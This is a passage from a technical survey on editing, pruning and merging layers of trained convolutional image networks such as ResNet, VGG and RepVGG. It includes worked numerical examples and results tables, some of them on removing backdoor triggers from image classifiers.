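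Features are harder to trace through a plain network because nothing in its design carries them unchanged from one layer to the next. Channel 17 of one VGG layer has no special connection to channel 17 of the next, which is a new combination of all the previous channels, so researchers have to identify a feature again in every layer. In a residual block with an identity shortcut, they can find exactly what the branch added to a channel by subtracting the channel's value before the block from its value after the addition but before the ReLU.

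## Editing a trained network at one layer or filter

Model editing alters a small part of a trained network's weights so that one behaviour changes and the rest stay the same. A typical case is a classifier that recognises cars on dry streets but not on snow. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which continues gradient descent on new labelled photographs. Editing can work with far fewer photographs, but only if a few weights somewhere in the network control the unwanted behaviour and little else.

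Editing one layer can change a behaviour that originates in another. In a plain network every feature passes through every layer, so an edit to a late layer can intercept a feature that earlier layers built. A successful edit is therefore better evidence that people can change a function at that layer than that the network computes it there.

### A convolution as a memory

Rank-one editing comes from work on networks that generate images. In 2020, Bau and colleagues changed one layer of such a network so that the network drew trees instead of domes. They treated the layer as a memory that stores pairs of vectors, called keys and values. The activations at one position of the layer's input are the key, and the activations it outputs there are the value. If an edit makes the layer return the value for road when given the key for snow, all later layers should treat snow as road.

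Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, adapted the method to classifiers. The edit replaces the layer's weight matrix W with

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ

Here d is the main direction of the keys at the positions that show the concept, and C is the sum of kkᵀ over the keys k from many other images. Λ is a vector with one number per output channel, which gradient descent adjusts until the concept's keys produce the desired values. The added matrix has rank one because all its rows are multiples of the same vector. For any key k, the output changes by

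(W' − W)k = Λ · (dᵀC⁻¹k)

The change always points along Λ, and only its size depends on the key.

Suppose W and C are both the identity matrix, the key is (1, 0) and its new value should be (0, 1). The layer currently outputs (1, 0), so Λ has to supply the difference, (−1, 1):

```
  W          Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ       W'
1  0         -1  0         0  0
0  1    +     1  0    =    1  1
```

The key (1, 0) now gives (0, 1). The key (0, 1) still gives (0, 1) because it is perpendicular to d. The layer now gives the same output for both keys, which is the aim if they stand for snow and road.

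The edit does change the value of a key that overlaps with both, such as (1, 1), which gave (1, 1) before and now gives (0, 2). The matrix C is there to prevent this. If (1, 1) occurs nine times in the other images and (1, 0) once, C has rows (10, 9) and (9, 9), and C⁻¹d becomes (1, −1), which is perpendicular to (1, 1). With the same Λ, the edited matrix has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). It still turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), and it leaves the value of (1, 1) unchanged. But it turns (0, 1) into (1, 0), because that key never occurred on its own in the images used to compute C. The method therefore protects the network's behaviour on typical inputs but may change it on unusual ones.

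Most convolutions have 3×3 filters, so W is not a single matrix. In *Edit at your own risk*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) add the rank-one matrix as a 1×1 convolution, which is equivalent to changing only the centre weight of each 3×3 grid. In a layer with 512 input and 512 output channels, this changes 262,144 of about 2.4 million weights. Only the 512 numbers in Λ are free parameters, because the images determine C and d.

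### The same edit inside a residual block

Now put the edited layer on the residual branch of a block. For the key (1, 0) the branch outputs (0, 1), as intended, but the shortcut still carries (1, 0), and the sum is (1, 1). Later blocks receive snow and road together. For the sum to be (0, 1), the branch must output (−1, 1), where the −1 cancels the old key. With W equal to the identity, Λ then has to be (−2, 1) instead of (−1, 1). (Greff and colleagues made the same point about learning a new feature.)

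Santurkar and colleagues warn that the shortcut can weaken or cancel an edit anywhere inside a block. In residual networks they therefore edit only the last convolution of a block and treat the shortcut as part of that layer's output. Gradient descent then adjusts Λ to move the sum after the addition toward the desired value, so the edit accounts for the shortcut. In a real block, the key of the last convolution lies inside the branch and differs from the block input carried by the shortcut, but the branch still has to supply the desired value minus the shortcut's contribution.

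This works because the branch of a standard residual block has no ReLU at its end, so it can output negative numbers. The cancellation is probably imperfect, though, because the shortcut's values vary from one snowy position to the next, while a rank-one edit can only add multiples of a single vector.

The rule also reduces the number of places to edit. An editor can change any of the 13 convolutions in VGG-16, but only one in each of ResNet-18's eight blocks. The block is therefore a useful unit for editing, because its output is the first point at which an editor controls everything that later layers receive.

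### Edits from a single example

Santurkar and colleagues edited VGG-16 to treat snow as road, using one ImageNet photograph of a police van and no class label. They marked the road in the photograph by hand, pasted a snow texture over it and ran both versions through the network. The keys for the edit were the snowy version's activations entering the last convolution, and the values were the original's activations leaving it.

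They tested the result on photographs of vehicles and other road objects in snow, with about 20 photographs for most of the seven classes. None of these classes was "police van", but the error still fell in several of them. Fine-tuning on the same example did not help, whether they retrained only the last convolution or every layer from there to the output. ImageNet's test set has 246 images that contain snow, and accuracy on these fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three more images misclassified.

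The second test used a residual network, the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. This network classifies a teapot as an iPod if the teapot has a paper label with the word "iPod" on it. The researchers edited the network so that the written word produced the same values as a blank label. They made each edit from a single example, either a photograph of a labelled teapot or an ImageNet picture of a can opener with the word pasted on. Both versions corrected every such error in photographs of six household objects.

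Fine-tuning only the edited layer corrected some of the iPod errors, and fine-tuning the later layers as well corrected most of them. But including the later layers also taught the network to associate "iPod" with teapots, the class of the training example, and it recognised real iPods less often. Fine-tuning reinforces any change that makes the labelled answer more likely, including a new link between the written word and that label, whereas the edit specifies only the representation of the word that later layers should receive.

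These real-world test sets are small, so Santurkar and colleagues also built a large artificial one. They used existing software to find concepts such as grass or road in photographs and to redraw them in another style, such as snow or graffiti. They then edited VGG and residual networks using examples from one class, and measured the share of the resulting errors that each method corrected:

(errors before − errors after) / errors before

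For a network that makes 50 errors before an edit, the score is 24% if it makes 38 afterwards and −20% if it makes 60. With only three examples, editing often reduced the errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points, even when the test images used a different texture of the same style. Fine-tuning helped with the class in the examples, but in other classes it usually caused more errors than it corrected.

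Besides the few examples, the researchers used 30% of the redrawn test images, which included other classes, to choose the layer and optimisation settings for each task. Fine-tuning had the same advantage, so the comparison is fair, but someone with only three photographs could not choose as well. The two real-world edits reused settings from the artificial test, so they are better evidence of how well the method works with only a few examples.

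The restriction to rank one seems to matter more than the theory of keys and values. When Santurkar and colleagues removed the restriction, the edits corrected far fewer errors, probably because the layer could then overfit the examples. Brown and colleagues kept the low rank but learned both vectors of the added matrix by gradient descent, without computing C. They concluded that much of the method's effectiveness comes from the low rank alone. But their simpler edits held up less well on blurred or otherwise degraded test images, so C may still be useful.

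### Which layer to edit

Santurkar and colleagues corrected more errors in VGG-16 the deeper they edited, and they used the last available layer for both real-world edits. Later work does not support choosing deeper layers as a general rule. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, edited eight layers of ResNet-18 one at a time to remove an unwanted response to a logo. The best layer depended on the dataset and on how the network had come to rely on the logo. Brown and colleagues found that the best single layer to fine-tune in a CLIP vision transformer varied with the task. Earlier layers worked better than later ones for reading house numbers.

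Trying every layer is slow, so Yang and colleagues estimate the best one in advance. They take an image with the logo and one without, and apply integrated gradients, a method for explaining the difference between two outputs. It multiplies the change in each activation by the average slope of the output over that change. For example, if the output is z² and z moves from 1 to 3, the change is 2 and the average slope is 4. Their product is 8, which equals the difference between the two outputs, 9 and 1.

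For a layer with activations h, the attribution of activation i is

Mᵢ = (hᵢ for the clean image − hᵢ for the corrupted image) · average of ∂f/∂hᵢ

where f is the network's output and the average runs over blends of the two images. The method then multiplies M by the direction in which a rank-one edit can act at that layer, M(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with k the key from the corrupted image. The layer with the largest result, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is the one to edit. The sum of the attributions would not help to choose, because in theory it is the same for every layer. Attributions of (3, 3) and (10, −4) both add up to 6, but their lengths are 4.2 and 10.8.

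Yang and colleagues rely on these sums being equal to compare layers fairly, and they offer a proof. The proof does not hold in general, because activations inside a network need not follow a straight line when the image does. For example, if a layer computes h = x² and the output is h², moving x from 0 to 1 changes the output by 1, but the formula gives ⅔. The score is therefore a rule of thumb, though a fairly good one. It picked the best layer in four of five ResNet-18 models, four of five 34-layer residual networks and one of two EfficientNets, and the best layer was always among the five it ranked highest.

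An edit changes the activations, so another layer may become the best target. The full method repeats the scoring after each round of editing and stops when the two images get nearly the same output or when overall accuracy has fallen too far.

The main test concerned backdoors. An attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images and labels them all as one class. The trained network then assigns that class to almost any image with the trigger. Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on such images and tried to remove the backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of images with the trigger that still end up in the attacker's class:

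| Method | Clean samples used | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.67% | 99.94% | 69.05% | 87.24% |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 90.83% | 73.07% | 65.95% | 79.91% |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 91.58% | 13.22% | 68.42% | 21.86% |
| Editing the final layer | 1 | 92.93% | 2.57% | 67.87% | 3.01% |
| Editing the chosen layers | 1 | 93.65% | 1.34% | 66.77% | 1.61% |
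| Editing the chosen layers | 20 | 93.61% | 0.26% | 68.84% | 0.12% |

Most of the benefit comes from editing the network at all rather than from choosing which layers to edit. With one sample, choosing the layers lowers the attack rate on ImageNet by 1.4 points and accuracy by 1.1 points compared with always editing the final layer. The choice mattered more when the trigger was a different logo. Editing the final layer then left an attack rate of 15.24% on ImageNet, while editing the chosen layers left 6.15% with slightly better accuracy.

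The same method can reduce a network's reliance on a spurious feature, one that happens to accompany a class in the training images. In one collection of skin lesion photographs, some of the benign examples show coloured patches stuck to the skin. An EfficientNet correctly classified 87.5% of the images with patches but only 61.5% of those without. Yang and colleagues took ten images with patches, covered the patches with skin from elsewhere in the same image, and used the results to edit the network. Accuracy fell to 62.5% with patches and was almost unchanged without them, at 61.0%, so the network lost most of the benefit it had gained from the patches but did not get better at judging the lesions themselves.

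Removing a backdoor may be easier than teaching a network about snow, because the network already handles the clean image correctly and the edit only has to connect the corrupted key to an existing value. Yang and colleagues add that a network trained on both kinds of image has already produced the corrupted key, so C can include it. Their proof simply defines C to include that key, and someone editing a network for snow could define C the same way.

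The best layer to edit is not necessarily the one responsible for the behaviour. Hase and colleagues found that locating a stored fact in a language model does not necessarily help to edit that fact. Similarly, in image networks, the score by Yang and colleagues predicts where an edit would have the most effect, not where the response to the logo arises.

### Choosing filters to switch off

Another approach starts with individual filters and asks what the network would do without them. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, introduced a method called COAR, short for component attribution via regression. For a given image, it works as follows:

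1. Set the weights of a random selection of filters to zero and record the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit.
2. Repeat this with many other random selections.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the margin from the filters left in place.

The fitted model is

margin ≈ b + Σ wᵢ, summed over the filters that remain

With three filters, b = 1 and weights of 2, 0.5 and −1.5, the predicted margin of the intact network is 2. Without the third filter it is 3.5, so switching that filter off should make the correct answer safer. The researchers tested the models on new random selections and measured the correlation between predicted and actual margins:

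| Network | Filters | Share switched off | Selections used for fitting | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 | 0.65 |

The correlations are surprisingly high for a linear model of a nonlinear network, though squaring them suggests that the linear model explains only about half of the variation in the margin. They decline slowly as more filters are switched off. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was still 0.68 with 15% of the filters off.

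Block deletion experiments had already suggested that the effects of deleting blocks one at a time do not sum to the effect of deleting them together, and COAR supports this for filters. When Shah and colleagues switched off one filter at a time in ResNet-50 and added up the effects, the sums had a correlation of only 0.34 with the actual margins. COAR instead fits each filter's weight to many random selections of filters, so the weight reflects what the filter contributes on average when some of the others are missing.

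To plan an edit, COAR compares each filter's weights on two sets of images: targets, whose predictions should change, and references, whose predictions should not. The score is

τ = (mean weight on targets − mean weight on references) / √(σ²_T/n_T + σ²_R/n_R)

where σ² is the variance of the weights in a set and n the number of images in it. Suppose a filter has a mean weight of −0.8 on 16 targets, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and of 0.1 on 36 references, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The denominator is √(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.14, and τ is about −6.4. The filter lowers the margin on the targets much more reliably than on the references, so it is a good candidate for ablation. The edit sets the filters with the most negative scores to zero, or those with the most positive scores if the aim is to make the network worse at something.

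Shah and colleagues tried this on residual networks with several aims:

| Aim | Filters set to zero | Accuracy on the targets | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget the ImageNet class "chain-link fence" | 8 | from 66% to 20% | overall accuracy preserved |
| Recognise birds against unusual backgrounds | 210 | from 64% to 83% in the worst group | average accuracy preserved |
| Classify photographs of faces in under-represented groups | 26 | from 47% to 85% in the worst group | overall accuracy down by 5% |
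| Ignore a backdoor trigger in CIFAR-10 | 25 | from 37% to 84% on images with the trigger | at most 1% on other images |

They also corrected individual misclassifications. Zeroing three filters changed one prediction from "keyboard" to the correct "ballpoint pen". They could correct every misclassified image in ImageNet's validation set this way, with a median drop in overall accuracy of at most 0.2%. The images whose outputs changed most after the ballpoint-pen edit also showed pen-like objects, so the three filters respond to something more general than that one image.

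The caution about deleted blocks also applies here, so the 25 filters may not be what implements the backdoor. Shah and colleagues point out that setting a filter's weights to zero systematically shifts the activations that later layers receive, rather than removing the filter from the network. Suppose a filter's output averages 5, and the next layer normalises it by subtracting 5 and leaving the scale unchanged, so that the result averages 0. With its weights at zero, the filter outputs 0 everywhere, which normalisation turns into −5. If a ReLU follows, the result is 0, which may be harmless. At the end of a residual branch, there is no ReLU before the addition, so the block adds −5 to that channel at every position.

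This matters for interpreting a filter's weight, but not much for editing, because COAR predicts the effect of exactly this intervention, including the shift. The intervention leaves the shortcuts intact. The count of 22,720 filters in ResNet-50 includes the first convolution and the three convolutions in each block, but not the projection shortcuts.

Shah and colleagues don't think ablation is the best way to edit a network. Ablation can only switch filters off, while a rank-one edit can give an input a new value. They suggest combining COAR with finer methods such as fine-tuning.

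### Editing features at the classifier

If a feature is a combination of many channels, switching off single filters is a blunt tool. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, first looks for the combinations. The method trains a sparse autoencoder, the tool Bozoukov used on Inception modules, on the 512 numbers that ResNet-18 produces by average pooling. It then rescales the weights of the final classifier:

w'ᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ · max(0, 1 ± α · |cⱼ|)

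Here wᵢⱼ connects channel j to class i, cⱼ measures how much the chosen feature involves channel j, and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign suppresses the feature and the plus sign strengthens it. With the minus sign, a weight of 2 on a channel with c = 0.5 falls to 1 at α = 1 and to 0 at α = 2. The factor depends only on the channel, so the edit has the same effect as scaling that channel just before the classifier. The edit leaves all the convolutions and shortcuts unchanged, so it avoids the problem of the shortcut but cannot change how the network forms a feature.

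Flovik tested the method on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. Suppressing the main feature for "church" reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and hardly affected the other classes. This is a weak test, because lowering a class's bias is enough to stop a classifier from predicting that class. Steering, which adds a vector to the activations at run time instead of changing the weights, did about as well, and so did a rank-one edit of the classifier.

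Suppressing a feature shared by several classes is more informative. One feature responded to tower-like shapes in both churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but had little effect on churches, probably because the network can also recognise churches by other features, such as steeples and stained glass. Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly, which suggests that the tower feature had counted against that class.

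The autoencoder's features were less distinct on CIFAR-100, where one responded to babies, boys and girls. Strong edits on this dataset affected other classes more. Steering along the same feature had nearly identical side effects, so Flovik attributes these effects to the autoencoder's features rather than the editing method.

How easily a network can be edited also depends on how it was trained, even when the blocks are the same. After fine-tuning with mini-batches of 8 to 16 images, Flovik could suppress every class almost completely with a moderate α. With mini-batches of 64 to 128, this worked for only some classes. Flovik's tentative explanation is that larger mini-batches lead to more entangled features.

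### Side effects, data and generality

The four methods need different kinds of data, and their tests cover different kinds of generalisation:

| Method | Examples for the edit | Reported side effects | Widest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santurkar and colleagues | 1 to 10 pairs of original and altered images | 3 of 246 snow images lost | other classes, and new textures of the same style |
| Yang and colleagues | 1 to 20 clean samples with corrupted counterparts | up to 2.3 points of accuracy when removing the backdoor in the table above | triggers in new positions and at other strengths |
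| Shah and colleagues | often 10 to 20 images or pairs per group, plus tens of thousands of ablation runs | usually small, but 5% on the faces | drawings of ImageNet classes |
| Flovik | pooled activations from many images | small with 10 classes, larger with 100 | a vision transformer and CIFAR-100 |

Rank-one editing needs the fewest images, but a person has to know what is wrong and produce a corrected picture, which is easy for a logo but harder for a subtle bias. COAR needs examples of the failure but no explanation of it. Its drawback is the computation it requires, though Shah and colleagues report that it still works well with two to five times fewer ablation runs. SALVE needs no labels to find its features, but someone must then work out what each feature means.

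The methods' accuracy is hard to compare even where the tests overlap, because the set-ups evidently differ in more than the way of editing. Both Yang and colleagues and Shah and colleagues used Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background misleads the network about the type of bird. Yang and colleagues raised accuracy in the worst group from 62.9% to 69.2% in a 34-layer residual network, using ten cleaned images. Shah and colleagues raised it from 64% to 83% in a 50-layer one. They describe their gain as similar to that of specialised methods such as robust optimisation, which concentrates training on the worst group, but a method of this kind reached only 63.6% in the experiments by Yang and colleagues.

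An edit can also do damage that doesn't show up in accuracy on ordinary test images. Brown and colleagues edited VGG-16 and a vision transformer with several methods and tested them on ImageNet photographs with added blur, noise, weather effects and other corruptions. The edited networks were almost always less accurate on these than the originals. Rank-one editing did less harm than fine-tuning the same single layer at every strength of corruption. Two edits at different layers could work equally well on the intended task but reduce robustness by different amounts, which is a reason to consider more than the size of the correction when choosing a layer. An edit may reduce robustness by redirecting keys that ordinary images never produced, as in the toy example with C.

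A simple remedy is to apply only part of the edit. Brown and colleagues use weights of (1 − α)W + αW', which for a rank-one edit equals W + αΛ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ. With α = 0.5, the weights move halfway from W to W'. As α increased in VGG-16, accuracy generally rose on vehicles in snow and fell on ImageNet, so a user can choose a compromise without editing again. The study's main results come from VGG-16 and vision transformers, so they don't establish whether edits at the end of residual blocks reduce robustness as much.

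The results for single edits also don't show how many edits a network can undergo without serious harm to its performance. Shah and colleagues corrected errors on ImageNet's validation set with a separate edit for each image. A median performance loss of 0.2% is negligible for one edit, but a hundred edits to the same network could interfere with each other or add up to a serious loss.

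## Removing, merging and converting layers

People also change trained networks to make them faster while trying to keep their predictions the same. They remove filters or whole blocks, or replace several layers with one. Some of these replacements are exact, so the network gives the same output for every image.

### Pruning channels

In a plain network, pruning a filter removes one output channel and the weights that the next layer applied to it. The inner channels of a residual block are just as easy to prune. In a ResNet-50 block whose narrow part has N channels, pruning a filter from either of the first two convolutions removes 13N weights in total, or 832 for N = 64.

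The output channels are harder to remove, because the addition needs the same channels from the branch and the shortcut. If channel 17 is removed from one block's output, it must also be removed from the shortcut, and therefore from every block in the stage. *C2S2* (2019) calls this a chain effect. In ResNet-50's first stage, removing one of the 256 channels in the residual stream changes eight layers: the last convolution of all three blocks, the first convolution of two of them, the stage's projection shortcut, and the two layers of the next stage that read the channel.

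A channel may be useless to one block and essential to another, so the decision to prune it has to cover the whole stage. *Group Fisher Pruning for Practical Network Compression* (2021) adds up the importance of all the tied channels and keeps or removes them together. Other methods prune only the inner channels of each block. *Slimmable Pruned Neural Networks* (2022) lets the branch and the shortcut keep different channels and fills in the missing channels with zeros before the addition.

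### Removing whole blocks

Pruning inner channels can never quite empty a block. Mobahi and Bartlett (2026), in *Hilbert Operator for Progressive Encoding (HOPE)*, explain what happens when almost nothing is left inside. The last convolution then outputs zero, and the batch normalisation after it turns this into a constant for each channel:

b = β − γμ / √(σ² + ε)

With β = 0.5, γ = 1, μ = 3 and a standard deviation of 2, b is −1. The block then subtracts 1 from that channel at every position, and the ReLU after the addition turns every activation below 1 into zero. This loses information that the shortcut alone would have preserved. Shah and colleagues warned of the same kind of shift when zeroing single filters. The last convolution also keeps all its output channels, so it still uses time and memory.

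HOPE therefore includes an operation that deletes the whole branch, constant included, and leaves only the shortcut. To decide when to use it, Mobahi and Bartlett give each filter a capacity, which is the typical size of its activations multiplied by the length of the vector of weights that the next layer applies to them. They estimate the activations from the stored batch-normalisation constants, so the method needs no images. Removing a filter with capacity c from a layer costs

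N · c / (E − c)

where N is the number of filters left in the layer and E is their total capacity. For four filters with a capacity of 1 each, the successive costs are 1.33, 1.5, 2 and infinity, so the method never removes the last one. Deleting a branch has a finite cost because the shortcut survives:

(N₁E₁ + N₂E₂) / S

The subscripts refer to the two inner layers, and S is the capacity of the shortcut. If S is 256 and both layers have 64 filters of capacity 1, the cost is 32. If pruning leaves eight filters in each layer, the cost falls to 0.5. At every step, HOPE divides the cost of each possible change by the number of weights it would save, then makes the change with the lowest result. It can also merge two similar filters into one.

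On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, HOPE preserved more accuracy than three simpler ways of ranking filters. But Mobahi and Bartlett don't report results with and without block removal, so it is unclear how much block removal contributes. Their estimate of S also assumes that the shortcut's activations come directly from one normalisation layer. In ResNet-50, those activations are a running sum that tends to grow from block to block, so the formula probably underestimates S in later blocks and overestimates the harm from deleting them.

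Wang and Wu (2023), in *Practical Network Acceleration with Tiny Sets*, compared removing blocks with pruning filters as ways to make a 34-layer residual network 16% faster, using only 50 training images to recover the lost accuracy. Removing the first few removable blocks and fine-tuning the rest of the network gave 66.5% accuracy on ImageNet. The best of four filter-pruning methods reached 64.1%, even though it used a more elaborate training procedure.

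Removing blocks has an advantage partly because it saves more time than pruning filters for the same reduction in arithmetic. According to an earlier version of the work, *Practical Network Acceleration with Tiny Sets* (2022), cutting the processing time to 35 milliseconds required a 12.7% reduction in arithmetic when dropping blocks and a 30% reduction when pruning filters. A graphics processor handles many channels in parallel, so removing some of them doesn't reduce the time proportionally.

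Wang and Wu repaired the damage from pruning by inserting linear layers around the pruned parts and training only those layers. This worked almost as well as fine-tuning the whole network. Testing a network after deleting a block, without retraining it, therefore overstates the permanent loss. Much of the initial damage seems to be a mismatch that a linear correction can fix.

### Folding branches into one convolution

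After training, a convolution can absorb the batch normalisation that follows it. Each filter's weights W become

W′ = γW / √(σ² + ε)

and its bias becomes b, the constant that an emptied branch leaves behind.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *RepVGG*, extended this to whole blocks. During training, a RepVGG block has three parallel branches: a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution and an identity shortcut. Each has its own batch normalisation, and a ReLU follows the sum. After training, the conversion takes three steps:

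1. Fold each normalisation into its branch, treating the identity as a 1×1 convolution that copies every channel.
2. Turn the two 1×1 filters into 3×3 filters by surrounding their weights with zeros.
3. Add the three filters and the three biases.

For a single channel, with a 1×1 weight of 2 and no normalisation, this gives

```
 3×3 branch      1×1 branch      identity        merged filter
-1  0  1         0  0  0         0  0  0         -1  0  1
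-1  0  1    +    0  2  0    +    0  1  0    =    -1  3  1
-1  0  1         0  0  0         0  0  0         -1  0  1
```

On the 3×3 patch from the first section, whose centre pixel is 2, the branches output 23, 4 and 2. The merged filter outputs their sum, 29. With several channels, the identity's central 1 appears only in the grid for the matching input channel.

The converted network is a plain stack of 3×3 convolutions and ReLUs, much like VGG. Ding and colleagues trained it and several older networks on ImageNet for 120 epochs and measured their speed on one graphics processor:

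| Network | Top-1 accuracy | Images per second | Multiply-adds (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepVGG-A0 | 72.4% | 3,256 | 1.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 71.2% | 2,442 | 1.8 |
| RepVGG-A2 | 76.5% | 1,322 | 5.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.3% | 719 | 3.9 |
| RepVGG-B2 | 78.8% | 460 | 18.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.2% | 430 | 7.6 |
| VGG-16 | 72.2% | 415 | 15.5 |

RepVGG-A2 does more arithmetic than ResNet-50 but runs almost twice as fast, because software libraries have especially fast routines for 3×3 convolutions and a plain network can discard each layer's input as soon as it has used it. With longer training, the largest RepVGG reached 80.5% accuracy on ImageNet. A year later, ConvNeXt-T exceeded that accuracy with about a sixth of the arithmetic.

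The branches matter only during training. Ding and colleagues trained versions of one RepVGG design with different branches, all of which convert to the same plain structure. Accuracy was 72.4% with the 3×3 branch alone, 73.2% with the 1×1 branch added, 74.8% with the identity branch added instead, and 75.1% with both added. Adding an identity filter directly to the 3×3 weights during training gave only 73.5%. They attribute the difference to batch normalisation, which isn't a fixed linear operation during training because it depends on the mini-batch.

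Converted networks can lose much of their accuracy when their weights are rounded to 8-bit integers, a form of quantisation used on many devices. *Make RepVGG Greater Again* (2022) reports that standard quantisation cuts RepVGG-A0's accuracy from 72.4% to 52.2%, while a redesigned block keeps it at 70.4%. *Re-parameterizing Your Optimizers rather than Architectures* (2022) reports a similar drop for a larger RepVGG, and avoids the conversion by training the plain network directly with a modified optimiser.

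The technique has spread nonetheless. *RepCaM++* (2025) applies it to video delivery and lists several successors designed for fast image recognition. *A Deformable Attention-Based Detection Transformer with Cross-Scale Feature Fusion* (2026), a paper on inspecting coil springs, reports that researchers have extended the technique to attention, normalisation and activation functions.

### When the branch contains a ReLU

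This folding doesn't work for an ordinary residual block, because a ReLU sits between the two convolutions in its branch. When Ding and colleagues put a ReLU inside RepVGG's branches, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 75.7%, but the network could no longer be converted.

RepVGG leaves out the ReLU inside the residual block, which seems to limit how deep the network can usefully be. In *RMNet*, Meng, Cheng and colleagues (2021) trained a residual network and a RepVGG, each with 133 layers, on CIFAR-100. The residual network reached 79.6% accuracy and RepVGG only 41.4%. At 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, RepVGG was less than a percentage point behind.

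Meng and colleagues found an exact way to turn an ordinary residual block into two plain layers. They give the first convolution extra filters that copy each input channel. The copies pass through the ReLU unchanged because the previous block's ReLU has already removed all negative values. The second convolution then adds each copy to the matching output channel, as the shortcut did.

Suppose x = 2 and the branch's two convolutions multiply by 1 and −0.5. The branch outputs −1, and adding the shortcut gives 1. In the converted version, the first layer outputs the pair (2, 2), and the second multiplies these by −0.5 and 1 and adds the results, which also gives 1. With C channels throughout, the converted block has 36C² weights instead of 18C², although most of the added weights are zero.

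The conversion also removes the restriction on pruning, because the network no longer has shortcuts. On CIFAR-10, Meng and colleagues' pruned plain networks were more accurate than pruned residual networks of the same speed.

### Merging layers after removing a ReLU

Another option is to remove the inner ReLU from a trained block and merge the two convolutions on either side of it. Researchers have several ways of finding ReLUs that a network doesn't need. Without the ReLU, two 3×3 convolutions are equivalent to one 5×5 convolution. In general, filters of widths k₁ and k₂ combine into one of width k₁ + k₂ − 1.

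A 5×5 convolution made by merging two 3×3 convolutions is often no faster than the original pair. With C channels, the merged layer has 25C² weights, while the pair has 18C². In Ding and colleagues' speed test, a 5×5 convolution did 2.8 times as much arithmetic as a 3×3 one but took over ten times as long.

Padding also makes the merger inexact. For example, if a network applies the one-dimensional filter (1, 1, 1) twice to a row of ones, adding a zero at each end before each pass, the first pass gives 2, 3, 3 and so on. The second gives 0 + 2 + 3 = 5 at the left edge. The merged filter, (1, 2, 3, 2, 1), gives 6 there because it includes the 1 that the first pass would have output just outside the row, which the second pass's padding replaces with 0. Away from the edges, the two methods agree.

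Shulzhenko, Spadaro and Tartaglione (2026), in *From Deep to Shallow*, avoid both problems by training the merged layer instead of calculating it. They replace each pair with a new 3×3 convolution and freeze the rest of the network. The training loss rewards correct labels, similar final predictions to those of the unmerged network, and similar activations after each merged block. These are the ImageNet results, where both accuracies come from networks that have already lost some ReLUs:

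| Network | Accuracy before merging | Accuracy after merging | Time saved on a Raspberry Pi 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 63.10% | 64.20% | 17 ms |
| ResNet-50 | 74.93% | 75.08% | 30 ms |
| MobileNetV2 | 70.44% | 70.47% | 2 ms |
| Swin-T | 77.54% | 77.51% | 28 ms |

Merging itself barely lowered accuracy here, but an intact ResNet-18 scores 69.76%, so removing the ReLUs had apparently already lowered accuracy by over six points. In a second test, which started from intact networks, merging three blocks of ResNet-18 lowered accuracy to 68.05%, and merging six blocks of ResNet-34 lowered it from 73.30% to 67.99%. The merged networks ran 1.12 to 1.17 times as fast as the originals. With 5×5 filters, they ranged from 1.14 times as fast to clearly slower, depending on the device.

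An intact ResNet-18 is more accurate than the modified ResNet-34 and does half as much arithmetic as an intact ResNet-34, so someone who needs a faster network would do better to start with ResNet-18.

Imitating each block separately was not always enough to preserve accuracy. In a ResNet-18 with four merged blocks, trained on CIFAR-10, matching only the activations after each merged block left accuracy at 10%, which is chance. Matching the final predictions as well raised it to 92.3%, close to the original network's 92.7%. On a harder dataset, matching the activations alone worked nearly as well as the full loss. Small errors in a block's output may do little harm or ruin the prediction, depending on how later layers use that output.

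### Training a network to need fewer blocks

Püttschneider, Heilig and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Optimal Control Perspective of ResNet Training*, encourage a network to finish its work early. They treat the blocks as time steps and the weights as controls that steer the activations towards a target. After each block, they obtain an intermediate prediction by skipping all later branches and sending the stream through the remaining shortcuts to the classifier. Training then minimises

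L(final prediction) + 0.02 · Σ L(intermediate predictions)

In a network with 54 blocks, the intermediate predictions together have about as much weight as the final one. Once an early block predicts well, later blocks gain little by changing the stream, and weight decay pulls their weights towards zero. The researchers then kept only the first 12 blocks, without retraining:

| Network and dataset | 54 blocks, normal training | 54 blocks, new training | First 12 of those blocks | 12 blocks, normal training |
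|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant width, CIFAR-10 | 93.05% | 91.64% | 91.26% | 91.43% |
| Constant width, CIFAR-100 | 71.94% | 69.18% | 66.66% | 68.77% |
| Three stages, CIFAR-10 | 93.28% | 92.91% | 78.64% | 85.93% |

In the constant-width network on CIFAR-10, the last 42 blocks add only 0.4 points after the new training. They add more with normal training, where 54 blocks do 1.6 points better than 12. The new training loses most of that gain. A 12-block network trained normally also beats the shortened one in every row, so the new training is mainly useful for finding a suitable depth.

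In the standard three-stage network, the first 12 blocks are all in the first stage and have only 16 channels. Removing all the later blocks lowers accuracy by over 14 points. Accuracy rises noticeably at the start of each later stage, which fits the earlier evidence that new features mostly arise there.

### One function, several block structures

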